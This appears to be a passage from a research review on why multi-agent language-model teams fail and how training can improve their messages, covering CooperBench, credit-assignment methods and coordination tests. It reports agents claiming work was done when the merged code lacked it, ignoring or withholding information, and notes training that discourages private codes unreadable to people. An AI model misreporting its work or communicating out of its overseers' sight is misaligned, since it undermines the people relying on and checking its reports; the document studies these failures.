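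The prompt probably encouraged this. It told agents to prevent merge conflicts, give exact file paths and line numbers, and divide files into sections that didn't overlap. It didn't ask them to agree on default values or on how the two features should behave together. Khatua and colleagues developed this prompt by fixing the failures they saw in earlier versions, and report that such changes helped only slightly. They don't report testing a prompt that asks agents to agree on behaviour.

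### Broken promises and wrong expectations

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share of failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectation: an agent has heard what its partner is doing but acts as if the partner weren't doing it | 42% | One agent said where it would insert a list of filters. The other proceeded as if that code would not exist. |
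| Broken commitment: an agent doesn't do what it promised | 32% | An agent promised a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it done. The merged code didn't contain it. |
| Failed communication: an agent doesn't share a plan, an answer or an update | 26% | One agent asked which approach its partner preferred and never got a reply. |

If these judgements are right, the most common failure was that the sender stated its intention and the recipient didn't act on it. In another run, an agent had already written a piece of code and warned its partner in capital letters not to add it. The partner added it anyway, with a mistake, and the faulty version ended up in the merged program.

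The boundary between broken commitments and merging errors is less certain. In some runs, the merge reported no conflicts but dropped one agent's work because the other had rewritten the surrounding code. An agent can therefore seem to have broken a promise when it did make the change. With only fifty runs, the shares of 32 and 26 per cent are also too close to rank.

Khatua and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that training may contribute to the wrong expectations. Developers train models to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user might be trying to mislead the model. In CooperBench, an agent can't check its partner's claims because the partner's code is in another copy of the codebase.

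The paper proposes that agents make their claims checkable. Instead of writing "I have added both parameters", an agent would paste the changed line into its message, supporting the claim with an observation. This would have exposed one broken promise in the audit, where an agent marked two new parameters as added but the merged function had only one. The paper also recommends that agents agree exactly where each will insert code and test the combined program before declaring it safe.

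Successful pairs sometimes did similar things unprompted. Both agents confirmed how they would divide the work, or they assigned exact line ranges, or one agent offered its partner two fully specified options. These patterns were rare. The models in the study date from 2025, so the success rates probably understate what current models can do. But Yan's report that managing agents wrongly assume shared knowledge suggests the problem of expectations was still present in April 2026.

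### How often do agents withhold information?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used catalogue of team failures, also lists withheld information. Its data cover more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 41.8 per cent of the failures in the catalogue came from the specification of the task or system, 36.9 per cent from misalignment between agents, and 21.3 per cent from poor checking of the result.

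The misalignment category separates several failures that look alike from outside. An agent may withhold information, ignore what a teammate has told it, fail to ask for clarification, or act against its own reasoning. These distinctions are useful because each failure has a different remedy. For example, telling senders to share more won't help if the recipient ignores its messages, a problem that resembles the most common cause of failure in CooperBench.

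The share for misalignment doesn't show how common withholding alone is. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) gives one estimate by applying Cemri and colleagues' definitions to conversations between three small models. Before those models had any extra training, a language model acting as judge found withheld information in 18.5 per cent of conversations. The figure may well be too low, because the tasks included HiddenBench, where agents often leave out private facts, and a judge can easily miss a fact that never came up. The researchers distinguish this judgement from a direct count of which private facts the agents shared.

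*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues also drew their categories from systems whose agents share a workspace and a program that directs them. In such a system, a teammate may find an unreported fact in the shared files. CooperBench's agents could not do this. When agents work for different people, an agent may even be right to withhold private information, because the other agent may not be entitled to it.

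## Can agents be trained to send better messages?

Developers train most language models to solve problems alone or to help a user, so it isn't surprising that agents withhold facts and ignore what teammates tell them. Davidson and colleagues concluded from their maze tests that collaboration is a separate ability that current training doesn't capture well. Developers can train for it with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. But an agent team gets one reward for the joint result, and a message affects that reward only through what the recipient does next.

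Suppose the kitchen agent reports where the plates are, and the team sets the table quickly. The report may have saved a long search, or the dining-room agent may have been heading for that cupboard anyway. If training credits everything the team did in a successful episode, it credits the report in both cases, along with any useless messages. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* that a shared reward can also encourage free-riding.

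### Credit for a single message

The most direct way to value a message is to change it and see what happens. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, do this with a method called C3:

1. A program restores the team to the moment before the message.
2. The sender writes several alternative messages.
3. The rest of the team finishes the task several times after each one.
4. Each alternative's credit is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

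Suppose the kitchen agent writes four versions of a message and the team tries each one four times. The message naming the exact cupboard leads to success every time, "in the kitchen" leads to success twice, and two irrelevant messages lead to one success each. The credits are +0.67, 0, −0.33 and −0.33, so training makes the exact message more likely and the irrelevant ones less likely.

With four tries per message, C3's ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 tries. A model trained to predict the rewards without rerunning the team reached 0.29. But a message's effect can fade in a long chain of agents. The researchers split the tries in half and compared how each half ranked the opening messages. The correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.64 with two agents to 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten, mainly because the choice of opening message hardly affected the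 longest chain's final answer.

In training, one agent planned a solution to a mathematics problem and another wrote it out. With replies limited to 512 tokens, teams trained with C3 solved 82.8 per cent of the problems in the MATH500 test, compared with 74.5 per cent for teams whose messages all received the same credit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 teams gained only 2.3 points over the untrained model, averaged over four tests. Both agents could read the problem, so these results provide little evidence about whether training helps agents report facts their partners can't see.

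C3 requires a complete record of everything that affects the outcome. A program can return a conversation or a simulated home to an earlier state, but not a real kitchen. Li, Tian and colleagues remove an agent's contribution and compare the results, but Chen, Sun and colleagues object that this measures the value of having the agent there, not the value of its particular message. Methods that assign credit to individual messages are still uncommon, and they form the sparsest category in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026).

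Teammates' replies can also help assign credit to parts of a message. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (2026), another model extracts facts from later messages, such as a correction to an earlier calculation. The original agent's model then scores the earlier message with and without those facts, and tokens that become more likely with the facts gain credit. Teams trained this way beat teams trained on outcomes alone by 8.9 points on average across six mathematics tests. When the researchers left out any of the steps that select useful facts, the method did worse than training on outcomes alone, because the replies also contained errors and irrelevant remarks.

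Developers can also reward agents for how they share and use information, as in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. Compared with rewarding outcomes alone, this added 21 to 25 points in total across seven tasks that the agents had not trained on, or about three points per task.

### Predicting the hidden state and the partner

Rerunning the team is often impractical, so many methods train a critic, a model that estimates how much reward the team can still expect. After each turn, the agents receive the credit

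*A = r + γV(next) − V(now)*

where *r* is the reward in that turn, *V* is the critic's estimate and *γ* discounts later rewards. In the earlier fork example, the team expects 13 points before the kitchen agent's report and 15 after it. If the message costs one point and *γ* is 1, the credit is −1 + 15 − 13 = 1, and it arrives before anyone has fetched a fork.

The critic can give this credit only if its estimates reflect the hidden state. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) therefore adds a small network to each agent. The network condenses what the agent has seen and read into a list of numbers, which goes to both the critic and the agent's language model. During training, the network also predicts the relevant hidden facts and the type of action the partner is taking. A program corrects these predictions after each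 episode, when the truth is known. The finished agents keep the network but no longer need the critic or the predictions.

The BCMAAC method still gives both agents the same credit for a turn, so it doesn't separate the effect of a good message from the effects of everything else they did.

Chen, Liu and Amato trained pairs of Qwen3-4B agents on six tasks of two to four turns:

- Resource gathering: one Minecraft agent can harvest wood and the other stone and iron, so each may see materials that only its partner can collect.
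- Bridge building: the agents build from opposite sides of a gap in which some pillars are hazardous decoys.
- Cross-lingual search: one agent searches English pages and the other Chinese pages.
- Multi-source search: one agent reads passages and the other reads tables.
- Phone and file tasks: one agent can only look things up, and the other can only make changes.

The main baseline, MAAC, has a critic but no belief network. The researchers also trained a single agent, and tested two versions of BCMAAC that make only one kind of prediction. The search tasks are scored by how well the answer matches the correct one, and the others by success rate, in per cent:

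| Task | Single agent | MAAC | Partner's action only | Hidden state only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource gathering | 70.1 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Bridge building | 30.1 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 94.4 |
| Cross-lingual search | 51.9 | 45.1 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Multi-source search | 19.7 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
| Phone | 55.8 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| Files | 66.9 | 58.9 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

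Predicting the hidden state helped more than predicting the partner's action in every task except bridge building, where the two agents' work has to join up. This resembles the result in Blocks World, where intentions mattered more when the agents' jobs were closely linked. The evidence is thin, though, because the bridge test used only three maps and results differed more between training runs than between the two versions. In the Minecraft tasks, the partner-only version also had extra training on which kinds of action to prefer.

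It is unclear how much training improved the messages. The reward included a small bonus for useful ones (0.08 points in the phone task, against 4 for completing it), but MAAC's agents received the same bonus. Chen, Liu and Amato don't analyse what the agents wrote or how much, so the agents may have learned to send better facts or to act better on the same ones. In the phone and file tasks, some of the gain probably came through messages, because the agent that makes the changes can't look anything up.

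### Rules drawn from failures

*LLawCo* trains household agents without a critic. A language model reads its own failed episodes, generates a reason for each failure, and condenses the reasons into at most five "laws". One model's laws included avoiding redundant actions, communicating only when necessary, and not repeating an action that keeps failing. The model then selects successful episodes that fit the laws and writes a justification for each action, citing one of the laws. Developers fine-tune the model on these examples and keep the laws in its prompt after training.

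The paper reports average gains of 4.5 percentage points on PARTNR-Dialog, a version of PARTNR with messages, and 6.8 points on the transport task TDW-MAT. It describes these as gains over the strongest baselines, but they match the margins over one baseline in each case, CommPARTNR and CoELA. Compared with the best communicating baseline for each model, the gains are 3.75 and 5.75 points. On PARTNR-Dialog, the results for silent agents, CommPARTNR's untrained agents and LLawCo were:

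| Model | Success, silent | Success, untrained with messages | Success, LLawCo | Messages per episode, untrained | Messages per episode, LLawCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 49% | 57% | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 70% | 75% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59% | 60% | 61% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64% | 70% | 74% | 1.2 | 1.6 |

LLawCo's average lead over silent agents was only 2.25 points, and the smallest model still did better without messages. This is less discouraging than the original PARTNR dialogue results, in which messages lowered success. Training roughly halved the messages from the model that wrote most, but two others wrote slightly more, so it didn't simply make agents terser.

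With Qwen3 14B, the laws and the fine-tuning helped only when used together. The success rate was 69 per cent with laws in the prompt but no fine-tuning, and 67 per cent with fine-tuning but no laws, neither better than the untrained agents. With laws written by people, the rate was 73 per cent, almost as high as with the learned ones.

The laws had a strong effect on whether an agent spoke. In 100 test situations from the transport task, a model with no laws chose to send a message 55 per cent of the time, and LLawCo did so 92 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the law "Begin with a Plan" with "Prioritize Immediate Action", LLawCo's rate fell to 19 per cent. The paper includes a few sensible messages, such as a request to put a candle on a particular table, but doesn't check messages systematically, so it isn't known whether the trained agents still write about objects that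 nobody has seen.

### Rewarding short messages

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optima*, trained Llama 3 8B to talk to a copy of itself. Their system, OPTIMA, scores each conversation as

*R = task score − λ₁ × (tokens / tokens in the longest conversation) + λ₂ / surprise*

The longest conversation is the longest of several attempts at the same question. Surprise measures how unlikely the conversation's strangest message is under the original model, so the last term discourages private codes that people couldn't read. The weights *λ₁* and *λ₂* set the importance of brevity and readability.

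The agents first try many formats, such as lists and tables, and the model learns from the best conversations. Training then repeats, with the model copying the highest-scoring conversations, learning from pairs of better and worse messages, or alternating between the two. To compare messages, a program continues the conversation from each one and averages the scores of the continuations, similar to C3.

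On questions whose evidence was split between two agents, the alternating method scored 74.2 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer and used 55 tokens. Untrained agents in free debate scored 25.9 and used 544. Some of the gain may not come from better communication, because the score penalises extra words in an answer and the trained model had been trained on this type of question.

To find the trade-off between accuracy and length, the researchers removed one term of the reward at a time. These are the scores on the same questions, with tokens in brackets:

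| Training method | Full reward | No length penalty | No readability term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the best conversations | 72.4 (61) | 72.4 (290) | 69.7 (45) |
| Compare pairs of messages | 66.1 (36) | 72.9 (183) | 63.0 (55) |
| Alternate | 74.2 (55) | 63.5 (220) | 66.7 (38) |

The length penalty cut tokens by about three quarters or more. The score fell 6.8 points with one method, did not fall with another, and rose 10.7 points with the third. Removing the readability term usually shortened messages further but always lowered the score.

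Printed examples suggest how rewarding readability changes the messages. The agents had to say which of two films came out later. Those trained with the full reward exchanged each film's title and year before answering. When the readability term was left out of the reward, the first agent wrote only "1968" and chose the other film before its partner had given that film's date. The guess was right, but the partner had to work out what 1968 referred to.

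Training changed both the content and length of messages in this study. In the handful of conversations the researchers inspected, short, structured facts replaced the early repetition. The researchers didn't count how often messages left out something necessary.

### Working with an unfamiliar partner

BCMAAC trains its two agents together, OPTIMA uses one model for both agents, and LLawCo's tests don't include mixed teams. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) explains that agents that train only with copies of themselves can settle on arbitrary conventions that fail with other agents. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) tests for this problem by training agents separately and then pairing them without further learning.

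Models can pick incompatible conventions even when they haven't been trained to communicate. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), one agent sees a cat or a dog and can signal to its partner, without losing points, by switching on a light. The team gains 10 points if the partner names the animal correctly and loses 10 if it doesn't. The first agent can also give up 5 points to show its partner the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. If the partner is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling scores zero on average, so showing the animal is better. But Gemini 3 Pro decided a light naturally meant a cat, while GPT-5.2 decided it meant a dog.

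Messages in ordinary language should transfer to new partners better than signals sent with a light. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) gives preliminary evidence from the card game Hanabi, where teams mixing two untrained models scored between the teams made up of only one of the models. In *Learning to Ask* (2026), a small model trained to consult an adviser generally kept its gains with advisers it had not trained with. It could lose much of the benefit, though, when the new adviser was a reasoning model whose developers withheld its unfinished reasoning. *Compositional RL* (2026) found that collaborative training still helped when models' work was combined in two unfamiliar ways, although this tested new procedures rather than new partners.

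Written rules may be the easiest part of training to pass on. When Hayler and colleagues gave different models the same general principles of coordination, the agents consistently paid to reveal the animal and earned the safe 5 points. LLawCo's laws are short and in plain English, so a developer could give them to an unfamiliar partner too. But the laws helped Qwen3 14B little without fine-tuning, so a partner given only the laws might not benefit much.
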